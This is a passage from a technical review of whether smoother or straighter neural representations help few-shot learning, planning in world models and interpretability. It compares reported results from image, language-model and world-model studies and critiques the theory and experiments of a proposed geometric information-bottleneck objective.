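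|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.6 | 74.3 | 230 | 342 |
| ImageNet | 56.7 | 59.0 | 8,873 | 13,780 |
| Textures | 61.3 | 63.4 | 135 | 64 |
| Fungi | 68.5 | 70.5 | 5,359 | 3,999 |
| Aircraft | 88.2 | 89.9 | 275 | 171 |
| Flowers | 84.3 | 85.3 | 130 | 89 |
| Quick drawings | 83.6 | 84.1 | 3,508 | 1,785 |
| Handwritten characters | 94.6 | 94.9 | 199 | 169 |

SAM flattened the loss on six of the eight datasets. The two largest gains in accuracy came on the other two, birds and ImageNet, where the loss became sharper.

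This measure of sharpness is unreliable because, as the example of a·b·x showed, two networks can compute the same function and still differ in sharpness. A few-shot learner that receives only the representations gets the same input from two such encoders, so this kind of sharpness can't determine its accuracy. Smoothness with respect to the input, by contrast, is a property of the representations themselves. Li and colleagues didn't measure it, so SAM may have worked partly by making the networks smoother.

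### Methods that smooth the features

In 2019 and 2020, when few-shot researchers mostly trained fairly small image networks from scratch, two teams tried smoothing the representation itself. Each reported the best results at the time on several standard benchmarks.

In *Charting the Right Manifold*, Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2019) used manifold mixup, a version of mixup that blends hidden representations instead of images. This discourages abrupt changes between classes, but it directly encourages smoothness only in the layers above the blend, which fits Kaufman and Azencot's finding that such blending hardly affects manifold curvature. Mangla and colleagues also describe mixup as making each class vary in fewer directions. According to Sorscher and colleagues' formula, this helps only if it reduces the total spread enough.

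Manifold mixup alone improved few-shot accuracy but still lagged behind the best methods of the time. Mangla and colleagues matched those methods by adding self-supervision, which means training on labels derived from the images themselves. One version trained the network to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another trained it to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned the network with mixup until its accuracy on validation images stopped rising.

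The combination of smoothing and the rotation task beat earlier methods by 3 to 8 percent on four benchmarks, but the gain can't all be credited to smoothing. The rotation task may help for almost the opposite reason, because it makes the encoder keep more detail. An encoder that has to tell which way up a dog is needs details that it could discard if it only had to recognise dogs, and some of those details may distinguish new classes.

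Rodríguez, Laradji and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Propagation*, smoothed the representations by mixing each one with those of similar images. For the images in a task, the method first computes the similarities

A_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / σ²),

where z_i is the representation of image i, σ² is a scaling factor and A_ii is set to zero. It divides each A_ij by √(D_i D_j), where D_i is the total similarity of image i to the others, and calls the result L. The new representations are

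z̃ = (I − αL)⁻¹ z = z + αLz + α²L²z + …

The method adds the features of each image's neighbours to its own, then those of its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. If α is between 0 and 1, more distant connections get less weight.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a task has two classes of six images each, all images in the same class are equally similar, images in different classes have no similarity, and α is 0.5. The calculation doubles the distance between the class means and shrinks each image's deviation from its class mean by about 9 percent. V falls to roughly a fifth of its original value, although the encoder's slope and curvature haven't changed. So tighter classes are enough to explain an improvement. But if an image lies closer to the wrong class, the same averaging pulls it further toward that class.

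The averaging also uses the unlabelled test images. Even without smoothing, learners that process all the test images together often do better than learners that classify them one by one. When extra unlabelled images were available, embedding propagation improved accuracy by up to 16 points. As with Belkin and colleagues' manifold term, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from smoothness and how much from better use of unlabelled data. Rodríguez and colleagues examined how smooth the class boundaries became, which is a different property from the smoothness of the encoder. Their training also included the rotation task.

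These results are now mostly of historical interest. Li and colleagues note that simple fine-tuning often beats elaborate few-shot methods when the new images resemble the training data. Many newer methods start from a large pre-trained model instead of training a network from scratch.

If tight classes matter more than a smooth encoder, the spread within classes should help predict how many labels a task needs. Gupta (2026) offers some evidence for this in *The Geometry of Saturation*. Gupta estimates the effective number of directions in which members of a class vary and divides it by the number of labelled examples per class. Across 49 tasks and three kinds of fixed features, this ratio correlated at 0.64 with the accuracy gained by doubling the labels. The correlation drops to 0.32 after accounting for the number of labels.

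The measure also depends on the scale of individual features, although Gupta claims it doesn't. If a class varies equally in two directions, its effective dimension is 2. Stretching one direction tenfold reduces this to about 1.06, even though an unrestricted linear readout could undo the stretch.

### Transfer from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes smoothness far more clearly than mixup does, since it greatly reduces both slope and curvature, as Srinivas and colleagues' comparison showed.

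*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks after adapting both to new datasets with few training images. The table gives their accuracy in percent. During adversarial pre-training, the attack could change each image by a distance of up to 3.

| New dataset | Ordinary, 100 images | Adversarial, 100 images | Ordinary, 400 images | Adversarial, 400 images |
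|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 23.5 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Japanese characters | 34.3 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 71.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 68.7 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 94.3 |
| Clothing | 66.1 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 18.6 | 21.7 |

A hundred images is about ten per class in every dataset except CIFAR-100, where it is about one. On house numbers and Japanese characters, the adversarially trained network did about as well with 100 labelled images as the ordinary one did with 400. The advantage also appears with larger samples. On house numbers, it was 14 points with 100 images, 25 with 400 and 22 with 800.

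The gains were largest on digits and characters, where outlines matter more than fine texture. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and not a meaningless patch. Such networks are smoother, because they are less sensitive to small changes in pixels, but they may also have learned to use different features, and either could explain the gains. Srinivas and colleagues used a gradient penalty to make networks nearly as robust as adversarial training did. If that penalty also reduced the number of labels needed by as much, smoothness would be a much more convincing explanation.

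More smoothing isn't always better. The study also included networks trained against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 4 or 8 steps out of 255. After adaptation with 800 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 79.0 percent for the network trained against the weaker attack, 76.0 percent for the one trained against the stronger attack, and 74.2 percent for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 32.6, 30.2 and 27.6 percent. On house numbers, training against the stronger attack worked slightly better. The best amount of smoothing seems to depend on the new task, as Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory predicts.

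Too much smoothing can make a network insensitive to the differences it needs. Gu (2026) trained networks on images that arrived piece by piece in different orders. One penalty discouraged the network from responding differently to different orders, and others encouraged consistent steps from layer to layer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the combined penalties raised accuracy from 9.7 to 11.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, they cut sensitivity to the order by 80 percent, but accuracy fell from 4.1 to 0.9 percent, about the level of random guessing.

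All of these networks were weak to begin with, so the results may not apply to good encoders. Gu's smoothness term also compares successive layers instead of nearby inputs. Gu describes tests on artificial data with 20, 50 and 100 examples per class, but doesn't report the resulting accuracies.

### Curvature and rare classes

A related problem arises when some classes have far fewer training images than others. *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) aims to keep rare classes from being at a disadvantage by balancing curvature between the classes' "perceptual manifolds", the sets of representations that each class's images produce.

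Reducing this kind of curvature can conflict with keeping each class tightly clustered. If the representations of a class lie on a sphere, doubling the sphere's radius halves its curvature but quadruples the variance of the class. If the class means don't move, the class becomes harder to separate from the others.

Curvature is also hard to estimate for classes with few images, which need the most help. Describing how a ten-dimensional surface bends in one direction away from its tangent plane takes 55 numbers, so 20 images don't provide enough points. Slightly altered copies of each image, like those Kaufman and Azencot use, would supply more points, but only very close to that image.

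Balancing curvature may not help with new classes, even if it works well for rare ones. The encoder trains on some images of a rare class, so it can learn features for that class. In few-shot learning, the encoder has to produce useful features for a class without having trained on any of its images.

### Preserving a useful shape instead of flattening it

Many recent few-shot methods start from CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, which place matching images and descriptions close together. It can therefore classify a photograph without any labelled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Adapting CLIP with only a few labels risks damaging this arrangement.

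Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Preserve and Sculpt*, address this by preserving the relations between images. They scale each representation to length 1 and compute the inner product of every pair in a batch of N images, both before and after fine-tuning. If S_ij and S′_ij are these two values for images i and j, the penalty is

(1/N²) Σ_ij |S_ij − S′_ij|.

When this penalty is zero, all distances and angles between the representations are the same as before. The whole set may have rotated or flipped, but its shape and curvature haven't changed. The penalty discourages changes in shape, so it would preserve a useful curve just as closely as a flat plane. A similar term preserves the relations between parts of the same image.

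The method also includes a class-tightening loss, which pulls images towards their class name and other images of their class, and pushes different classes apart. With 16 labelled examples per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 85.4 percent with plain fine-tuning, 86.4 percent with preservation alone, 86.2 percent with the class-tightening loss alone, and 86.9 percent with both.

Preservation helped most when labels were scarce. Adding it to the class-tightening loss improved results by 1.20 points with one example per class, 0.87 with four and 0.65 with sixteen. Tighter classes probably don't explain this gain. On the four datasets where Chen and colleagues measured how well the classes separated, the full method separated them about as well as the class-tightening loss alone. They didn't measure curvature or the encoder's sensitivity to its input.

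Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, used a stricter constraint. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and learns a few extra vectors that go into the model along with its normal input. For each image, Yang and colleagues add the cost

1 − h·z,

where z is the original representation and h the adapted one, both of length 1. They add a similar cost for text, and they also average the original and adapted representations, which halves the angle between the result and the original.

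In the main test, the model was trained on some classes and then had to recognise others from their names alone. The new classes had no labelled images, so this isn't few-shot learning of those classes, but it does show how adaptation affects the rest of the representation.

| Version | Accuracy on trained classes (%) | Accuracy on new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without any tuning | 69.3 | 74.2 |
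| Prompt tuning without constraints | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| With the similarity costs alone | 82.9 | 76.5 |
| Full method | 85.8 | 78.7 |

The similarity penalties raised accuracy on new classes by 12 points, but 10 of those points only recovered accuracy that unconstrained tuning had lost. In separate few-shot tests, the full method also did better on average than competing methods at every number of labelled examples tested, from 1 to 16 per class.

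Yang and colleagues also measured how far prompt tuning moved the representations away from CLIP's original ones. They fitted a flat 64-dimensional subspace to the original representations of images from the new classes, then calculated how much more of the adapted representations than of the original ones lay outside it. Their method produced a smaller increase than a standard prompt-tuning method and was more accurate on the new classes. However, representations can bend sharply within the subspace without leaving it, so this measure doesn't test whether they are flat.

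## Do straighter paths help language models and world models learn from less data?

The image experiments tested whether an encoder helps a readout learn new classes. A language model can instead learn from a few examples in its prompt or from fine-tuning on a small dataset. Researchers have studied path curvature in both settings and in world models, which predict the effects of actions so that a robot or game agent can plan.

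### Why a straight path is easier to predict

In 2019, Olivier Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the human visual system turns natural videos into straighter internal paths. The proposed benefit is prediction. If a path is straight and its steps are equal, the next point is simply the last point plus the last step:

x̂_{k+1} = x_k + (x_k − x_{k−1}).

In 2023, Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko found that language models trained to predict the next word straighten the path through a sentence in their deeper layers. They suggested that this makes the next word easier to predict.

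This kind of extrapolation is better than guessing that nothing will change only when the path turns by less than 60 degrees. If every step has length ℓ and the path turns by an angle c, extrapolation misses by 2ℓ sin(c/2), while guessing no change misses by ℓ. Reducing the turn from 120 to 90 degrees straightens the path, but extrapolation still misses by 1.41ℓ. A straighter path might still be easier to predict in some other way, because a network can use more than the last two points.

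### Straightening within a prompt

Hosseini and colleagues used Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, to test whether paths also straighten as a model learns from its prompt. On 600 story passages, the paths straightened most in the middle layers, and much less when the researchers shuffled the words.

They then placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model sequences of up to 1,024 tokens from a random walk on the grid. To predict well, the model had to infer which words were neighbours. Late in the sequence, it gave clearly higher scores to valid neighbours than to other words, and the paths through new five-word walks were 0.75 standard deviations straighter than early in the sequence. The same happened on a hidden grid where each of 16 positions could produce any of four words. Paths straightened there even for pairs of words that had never appeared together in the prompt.

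Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening had a correlation of 0.87 with the gap in score between neighbours and other words. With only five points, this correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both quantities may rise with context length for separate reasons.

The result also doesn't show that the model extrapolates. Each step of a random walk is random, so the model can't extrapolate its direction. In the middle of the grid, the walk can continue straight, turn left, turn right or go back, so it turns by 90 degrees on average. A path through three unrelated points turns by about 120 degrees. So if the model only arranged the words like the grid, its paths would count as straighter than paths through unrelated points.

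Results differed for prompts with eight solved examples. Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening separately in the question, the formatting and the answer. They also gave the model riddles with five possible answers, preceded by either eight solved riddles or none. The table shows how straightening changed.

| Part of the prompt | Countries and capitals, as examples accumulate | Riddles, with eight examples instead of none |
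|---|---|---|
| Question | fell sharply after the first example, then levelled off | no significant change |
| Formatting, or list of choices | rose steadily | rose |
| Answer | no significant change | fell |

The steady rise came in the line break and "A:" before each answer, which are identical every time. Other tasks, such as counting the colour words in a list of animals, showed much the same pattern. When the task was to choose the last of five items, the formatting and the answer became less straight, then recovered. Straightening thus seems to reflect how predictable the text is, not whether the model has learned the rule that connects questions to answers.

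The few-shot analysis, however, covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether paths are straighter when the model succeeds than when it fails. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't alter any paths in the grid or few-shot experiments to see whether performance changed.

*Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar correlation in models that process both images and text, where smoother paths accompanied answers better grounded in the image. But the method adds noise to the visual information rather than penalising curvature, so the smoother paths may be a side effect.

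### Semantic Tube Prediction

To find out whether straight paths help, someone has to impose them. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, did this while fine-tuning language models. For each training sequence, they pick three positions s < r < t at random and add

λ [1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)]

to the ordinary next-token loss, where h is the representation in the last layer. The added term is zero when the three representations lie in order on a straight line. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes all three anyway.

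Huang and colleagues justify this with their Geodesic Hypothesis. A geodesic is the shortest route along a surface, and over a short enough distance it looks straight. They propose that a sequence without errors follows a geodesic on a smooth surface of meanings, and that any sideways movement is noise. They borrow this idea from the principle of least action in physics rather than deriving it from how language models work.

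The hypothesis also conflicts with their own construction. They represent a growing text as a long list with one empty slot for each future token. Each new token fills a different slot, so the path turns 90 degrees at every step. Paths in the model's last layer could still be straight, but the argument can't establish that.

Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model's loss term was about 1.4, which corresponds to a turn of about 114 degrees. Huang and colleagues compare this with Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle, which would score about 1 in many dimensions. Three unrelated points would score about 1.5, so the representations behaved more like unrelated points. With λ = 0.08 the term fell to 0.6, or about 66 degrees, so the paths were much straighter but still far from straight.

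In the best-known result, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on NL-RX-SYNTH, a synthetic dataset for turning English descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). With the penalty and one sixteenth of the data, the model was as accurate as one fine-tuned without the penalty on all the data. Halving the data clearly reduced accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning but barely affected it with the penalty. The trend was similar in models with three and eight billion parameters.

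This reduces the number of labelled examples needed but not the computation, because training on a sixteenth of the data ran for sixteen times as many passes. Some patterns in the dataset end in ".\*" and others in ".\*.\*", which mean the same thing, so the test seems to reward copying the dataset's notation as well as understanding the description. Ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline, got 29.9 percent of the first kind right and 28.0 percent of the second, compared with 88.5 and 68.0 percent with the penalty. Some of the reduction in examples may come from learning the notation faster.

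The penalty also improved accuracy on five other datasets: a human-written version of the regular-expression task, school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries (Spider), factual questions (NQ-Open) and choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag). It helped several other model families too. But those comparisons used the usual amount of data. Huang and colleagues reduced it only on NL-RX-SYNTH.

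### Why plain straightening did worse

Huang and colleagues also tried penalising the angle between each step and the next, which is the path curvature that Hosseini and colleagues measure. This penalty gave the lowest accuracy of the four types tested, significantly lower than the random-triple penalty over five runs (p = 0.00003).

A penalty on successive steps responds to noise at every token, while a penalty on random triples is mostly unaffected by it. Suppose each token moves the representation one unit along a line, but random noise of typical size 2 displaces every point. The path then turns by about 109 degrees between successive steps. If we measure the turn using points 20 tokens apart, it is only about 14 degrees, because the steady movement outweighs the noise.

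If a path follows a circle and turns one degree per token, the penalty on successive steps is almost zero. But three points spaced 90 tokens apart on that circle form a right angle, for which Semantic Tube Prediction's random-triple penalty would be large. Semantic Tube Prediction therefore mainly discourages long-range bends, and its success isn't evidence for penalising local curvature.

### Does the result break a scaling law?

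Huang and colleagues describe the sixteenfold saving as "directly violating the data term of Chinchilla-style scaling laws". These laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many pre-training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the next-token loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants, and the last term describes how the loss falls as D grows.

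The experiment doesn't test this formula. It measures accuracy on a narrow task, starting from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, and it repeats a small dataset many times. The formula predicts next-token loss, which the penalty hardly changed during training even though accuracy improved.

Even if the penalty cut the data needed by a factor of 16 at every dataset size, the power law would keep the same exponent. Replacing D with 16D turns the last term into (B/16^β)/D^β, which only makes the constant smaller, and researchers already expect the constants to depend on the training method. To show a stronger effect, one would have to pre-train models with and without the penalty on several amounts of text, and find that the penalty increases β, so that the loss falls faster as the amount of text grows.

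The paper's mathematical argument is limited too. It gives a lower bound on how much data training needs and shows that the bound falls as noise falls. This doesn't guarantee that less data will be enough, because training may need more than the bound.

### Later tests on language models

In *Semantic Step Prediction*, a course project from April, Yuan (2026) applied the penalty to mathematical reasoning. Yuan put a special marker between the steps of each solution and straightened the path through the markers. A comparison version used random tokens, as Huang and colleagues had done. Yuan started all versions from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K. The table shows the error from predicting one step ahead in a straight line, relative to the squared length of the representation.

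| Training | Prediction error | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 73.0 |
| With penalty on random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9 |
| With penalty on solution steps | 0.006 | 73.0 |
| Penalty on solution steps alone | 0.006 | 69.3 |

In this experiment, straightening the path through the solution steps cut the prediction error a hundredfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not improve accuracy. Both models solved 963 of 1,319 problems.

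The poor result for random tokens is less informative because Yuan gave the penalty a weight of 1, while Huang and colleagues used weights between 0.005 and 0.04 on GSM8K. They warned that accuracy can drop abruptly when the penalty is too strong. Yuan also trained only a small set of added parameters and didn't test smaller training sets, so the project neither confirms nor refutes the sixteenfold saving.

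Yuan's paths weren't exactly straight either. A small neural network predicted later steps with a third to a twelfth of the error of straight-line extrapolation, so the paths still curved in a regular way. A language model may need such curves. If the last layer's representations lay on a line, like the numbers 1 to 7 in the earlier example, each word could score highest on only one unbroken stretch of it. A path that moved steadily forward along the line couldn't produce "the dog chased the cat", because the model has to rank "the" highest at the start, then "dog", then "chased", then "the" again.

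Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, prove a more general version. If every representation lies within a distance δ of a line, the model's next-word probabilities lie close to a family with only two adjustable numbers, and the possible deviation shrinks in proportion to δ. They therefore limit the sideways movement without trying to remove it. For each token they compute

V_t = (distance from the line)² / (distance from start to end)²,

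where the line joins the representations at the start and end of a segment. They penalise the model only when V_{t+1} exceeds γV_t + τ, with γ below 1. If the condition always holds, V never exceeds τ/(1 − γ), so the path stays inside a tube of known width. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, for example, V is at most 0.1, and the tube's radius is about a third of the segment's length.

In one experiment, γ = 0.95 gave 86.8 percent accuracy, while the stricter γ = 0.8 gave only 28.7 percent. Without the division in V, the model lowered the penalty by shrinking all its representations, and accuracy fell to 6.3 percent. Jacobian penalties have the same rescaling problem.

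Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beats Semantic Tube Prediction by about six points on GSM8K and four on NQ-Open. They also found that it learned better from moderately reduced datasets. Their results support the view that some straightening helps fine-tuning, but their method has three settings to tune instead of one, and the best values differ between tasks. Like the work on Semantic Tube Prediction, theirs covers only fine-tuning, with models of up to eight billion parameters.

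### Straighter paths for planning

In a world model, an encoder turns each camera image into a representation, and a predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and an action. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted representation is close to the goal's.

This search can fail if distance in latent space is misleading. In a U-shaped maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall look close together, but the agent has to go around the wall to get from one to the other. A planner that only reduces the distance will push the agent against the wall. If the route were a straight line of equal steps in latent space, the distance would be proportional to the number of steps remaining. Isomap uses the same idea to unroll the Swiss roll.

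Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between successive steps to the prediction loss. They also prove that straightening can make the search easier in a simple case. Suppose the next representation is Az + Ba, where z is the current one and a the action, and A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε. The planning cost then has steep and shallow directions, and gradient descent is slow when their curvatures differ greatly. For a plan of K steps, the ratio between the largest and smallest is at most

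κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^{2(K−1)},

where κ(B) measures how unevenly actions affect the representation. With κ(B) = 1 and five steps, the limit is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and 6,561 when ε is 0.5. Real predictors aren't linear, so this explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Wang and colleagues tested models on four tasks: moving between two rooms through a door, navigating each of two mazes, and PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Some models used DINOv2, a pre-trained image encoder, with or without a small trainable layer on top. Others used an encoder trained from scratch. The table shows the percentage of goals reached when the system planned all its actions in advance.

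| Encoder | Two rooms | U-shaped maze | Larger maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 56.0 |
| DINOv2 with trainable layer | 80.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| The same, with straightening | 90.7 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 77.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 1.3 | 14.7 | 18.7 | 71.3 |
| The same, with straightening | 84.7 | 64.7 | 80.7 | 70.7 |

With DINOv2, the penalty raised success by 50 points in the U-shaped maze and by 7 to 11 points elsewhere. On three of the four tasks, the trainable layer alone improved results more than the penalty did. The large gains for encoders trained from scratch are partly due to a poor baseline, because training without the penalty was unstable. When the system could replan as it went, straightening still helped in all eight comparisons in the table, and success in the U-shaped maze with DINOv2 rose from 81 to 100 percent.

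A penalty on the size of each step, ‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖², didn't improve planning on PushT, and stronger versions made it worse. So the benefit of straightening came from the direction of the path, not from slow change. In another test, touching the right-hand wall of a maze moved the agent instantly to the left-hand side. The straightened model planned a route through this shortcut in one example, even though the two sides look far apart. This suggests that the latent space encoded which places were a few steps apart, not only which images looked alike.

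The comparisons use the same recorded movements with and without the penalty, so they show that straightening helps the planner use what the model has learned, but not that it reduces the amount of training data needed. The task also doesn't involve new classes or examples in a prompt.

### Is the straightest path the best one?

World models often straighten their paths without a penalty. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that learns directly from pixels. During training, its paths became straighter than those of a model with an explicit penalty on abrupt changes. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports a variant with still straighter paths and better planning, also without a curvature penalty. In these cases, straight paths may be a result of learning the environment well rather than the reason for better planning.

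In other comparisons, straighter paths did not go with better results. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compared several models on a task that involved moving a cube. LeWorldModel had the straightest paths but reached fewer goals. Training the representations to match the robot's physical state improved planning on all four tasks but made the paths on the cube task less straight. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of flying drones, a model that reconstructs its input had straighter paths than the proposed JEPA model (average cosine 0.95 against 0.75).

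Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, added Wang and colleagues' penalty to LeWorldModel. They also proposed an alternative that makes the path turn when the actions turn:

average of [cos(Δz_t, Δz_s) − cos(a_t, a_s)]²,

where Δz_t is the step that follows action a_t, and the average covers all pairs of different steps in a short window. If two actions are at right angles, the matching steps in latent space should be too. The table gives success rates in percent for a planner that tries 128 random action sequences at a time and refines the best ones.

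| Task | No penalty | Straightening | Matching the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Moving a cube | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Two rooms | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Reacher, a jointed arm | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Straightening helped a lot on two tasks, but on the others the changes were smaller than the variation between runs. On PushT, LeWorldModel's paths were already fairly straight. With another planner, matching the actions raised success on PushT from 64.0 to 77.3 percent, while straightening raised it only to 64.7 percent.

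Matching the actions also fits Wang and colleagues' theorem better than their own penalty does. In the theorem's ideal case, A is the identity, so the representation moves only in response to actions. Its path is straight while the agent keeps moving in the same direction and bends when the agent turns. A penalty on every bend discourages the model from representing those turns. Matching the actions has a weakness on the jointed arm, though, because the same action moves the fingertip in different directions depending on the arm's position.

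*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (November 2026) varied the strength of the curvature penalty on four tasks. A well-chosen strength improved planning, but too strong a penalty could harm it, as with the penalties on language models.

### Can people read a straighter path?

None of these studies tested whether people find straighter representations easier to understand. Wang and colleagues trained a separate decoder "for interpretability", which turned the representations back into clear images, so the representations kept enough information to redraw simple scenes. Their maps of distance to the goal are more relevant to that question. After straightening, these closely resembled maps of the true number of steps, so a person could in principle use the distance to judge how near the agent is to its goal.

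Fu and Ning measured how well a linear readout could recover physical movement from each step in latent space. On PushT, the readout explained 81 percent of the variation without a penalty, 83 percent with straightening and 90 percent with matched actions. On the jointed arm, the figures were 95, 97 and 90 percent, respectively. Straightening therefore made movement slightly easier to recover linearly on both tasks, which might help researchers who look for concepts as directions in latent space.

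In a language model, the smoothness of the path is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. When Yuan used smoothness to detect errors in step-by-step maths solutions, the AUC was 0.51 for the original model and 0.56 for the straightened one, barely better than guessing. Yuan also cites earlier work in which less predictable representations accompanied correct answers to hard problems.

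## What does the study that makes both claims together show?

Most of the experiments so far tested either interpretability or learning from few examples. Katende's Variational Geometric Information Bottleneck (V-GIB) is meant to improve both with one training objective. People can recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once, while networks usually need many examples. Katende proposes that this is because human concepts occupy simple surfaces of few dimensions, so a new example fits into a structure that already exists. A network that learned such surfaces should need fewer labels, and its representations should be easier for people to understand.

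Katende defines an encoder's "structural understanding" as U(φ) = I(φ(X); Y) − β C(φ), which the encoder should maximise. The penalty C, given at the start, has one term for second derivatives and one for dimension. Dividing U by the number of labels N gives the "interpretive efficiency", E = U/N. Of two encoders trained on the same labels, the one with the higher efficiency keeps more information about the label, has a simpler geometry, or both.

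The November 2025 version reports 81 percent accuracy against 42 percent for a baseline, an efficiency ratio of 1.32, and expert ratings above 4 out of 5. A revised version reports new experiments in which V-GIB beat ordinary training on two image datasets with every number of labels tested. Katende has also published the code.

### What the objective rewards

Katende's theory assumes that the encoder is bi-Lipschitz, so the encoder never maps two different inputs to the same representation. It therefore loses no information about the label, and I(φ(X); Y) is the same for every such encoder. A bi-Lipschitz map also preserves the dimension of a surface. The only part of U that still differs between encoders is the second-derivative term, which is zero for an encoder that copies its input. Under the theory's assumption, then, no representation has more "structural understanding" than the raw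 pixels.

Without the assumption, an encoder can give up information to make its representation simpler, but it can also lower the penalty just by shrinking the representation, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Katende trains a version that adds random noise to the representation, which discourages shrinking because the noise would obscure a smaller signal.

### The error bound

The main theorem of the first version limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

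(error on new data) − (training error) ≤ a √((d log N + log(1/δ))/N) + b β κ_max.

Here a and b are constants, d is the dimension of the surface the data lie on, and κ_max is a bound on that surface's sectional curvature, a form of intrinsic curvature.

Both d and κ_max describe the data, so making the encoder smoother doesn't lower the bound. The penalty appears only through its weight β, and raising β makes the bound worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that it is better to train without the penalty. Katende attributes the last term to forcing a simple geometry on curved data. Doing so may well increase error, but the increase should appear in the training error. Restricting the choice of encoders gives a network fewer ways to overfit, so it is odd for the gap between training and test error to grow.

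The first term doesn't help much with few labels. Even if a were 1, the term would be 1.19 for ten-dimensional data, 25 labels (five classes with five examples each) and δ = 0.05, but a gap between two error rates can't exceed 1.

The proof also has a flaw. Katende assumes only that the predictor on top of the encoder has a limited slope, and then measures the variety of possible predictors by the number of small cells needed to cover the data surface. But a predictor can take a different value in each cell. If a three-dimensional surface needs 1,000 cells, and the predictor can be slightly high or slightly low in each, there are 2^1000 possible predictors. The logarithm of that number is 693, compared with 6.9 for the number of cells. Without further restrictions on the predictor, the gap can shrink far more slowly than the theorem states.

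A corollary then compares two encoders with the same training error and concludes that the one with lower curvature and lower dimension has the smaller gap. The proof replaces the data's curvature and dimension with the encoder's, which the theorem doesn't justify. It also infers a smaller gap from a smaller upper limit, but the encoder with the smaller limit can still have the larger gap. Bi-Lipschitz encoders all preserve dimension, so no two of them can differ in dimension as the corollary requires.

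The revised version improves on this. The β term is gone, and the bound becomes

a √((d_φ log(bN) + log(1 + C_φ) + log(2/δ))/N),

where d_φ is the dimension of the surface containing the representations and C_φ depends on its curvature, its volume and how close it comes to touching itself. Katende also adds an explicit assumption that limits the variety of predictors, which closes the hole in the proof. This bound concerns the curvature of the set of representations. The objective, however, penalises the second derivatives of the encoder, which can favour a different representation, as the half-circle showed. The experiments in the revised version penalise neither of these by default, but the encoder's slope. Munn and colleagues' bounds have weaknesses of their own, but they do contain the slope.

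### Does lower curvature preserve more information?

Another theorem describes what happens as β changes. For each β, let φ_β be the best encoder. Katende proves that along this series of encoders

dI/dC = β.

This is because a small change to the best encoder can't improve the objective, so any gain in information about the label must exactly offset the added penalty for complexity. If β is 0.1, allowing one more unit of complexity adds 0.1 units of information.

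Since β isn't negative, information rises with complexity. A stronger penalty gives a smoother encoder that retains less information about the label. The first version's proof ends with the statement that the frontier is "strictly decreasing in C", which contradicts the formula above it, but the revised version corrects this.

The theorem doesn't refute the claim about few-shot learning, because an encoder that keeps less information could still need fewer labels. But it doesn't support the claim either, since the same derivation works for any differentiable cost C, whether or not C measures curvature.

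### The first experiments

The synthetic test in the first version uses data that Katende calls a Swiss roll, but the data has a single parameter, so it forms a curve instead of the usual sheet. A curve has no intrinsic curvature, so the theorem's κ_max term would be zero and the test can't check it. The training loss also penalises the encoder's slope instead of its second derivatives, because of the ReLU problem described earlier. The published algorithm takes derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the input, which is closer to measuring the flatness of the loss.

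The abstract announces experiments in few-shot settings, but the first version contains no results on few-shot benchmarks. Its evidence on real images has other problems:

- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy and curvature rose together, with a correlation of 0.93. This is the opposite of what the claim suggests, though a third factor could have raised both.
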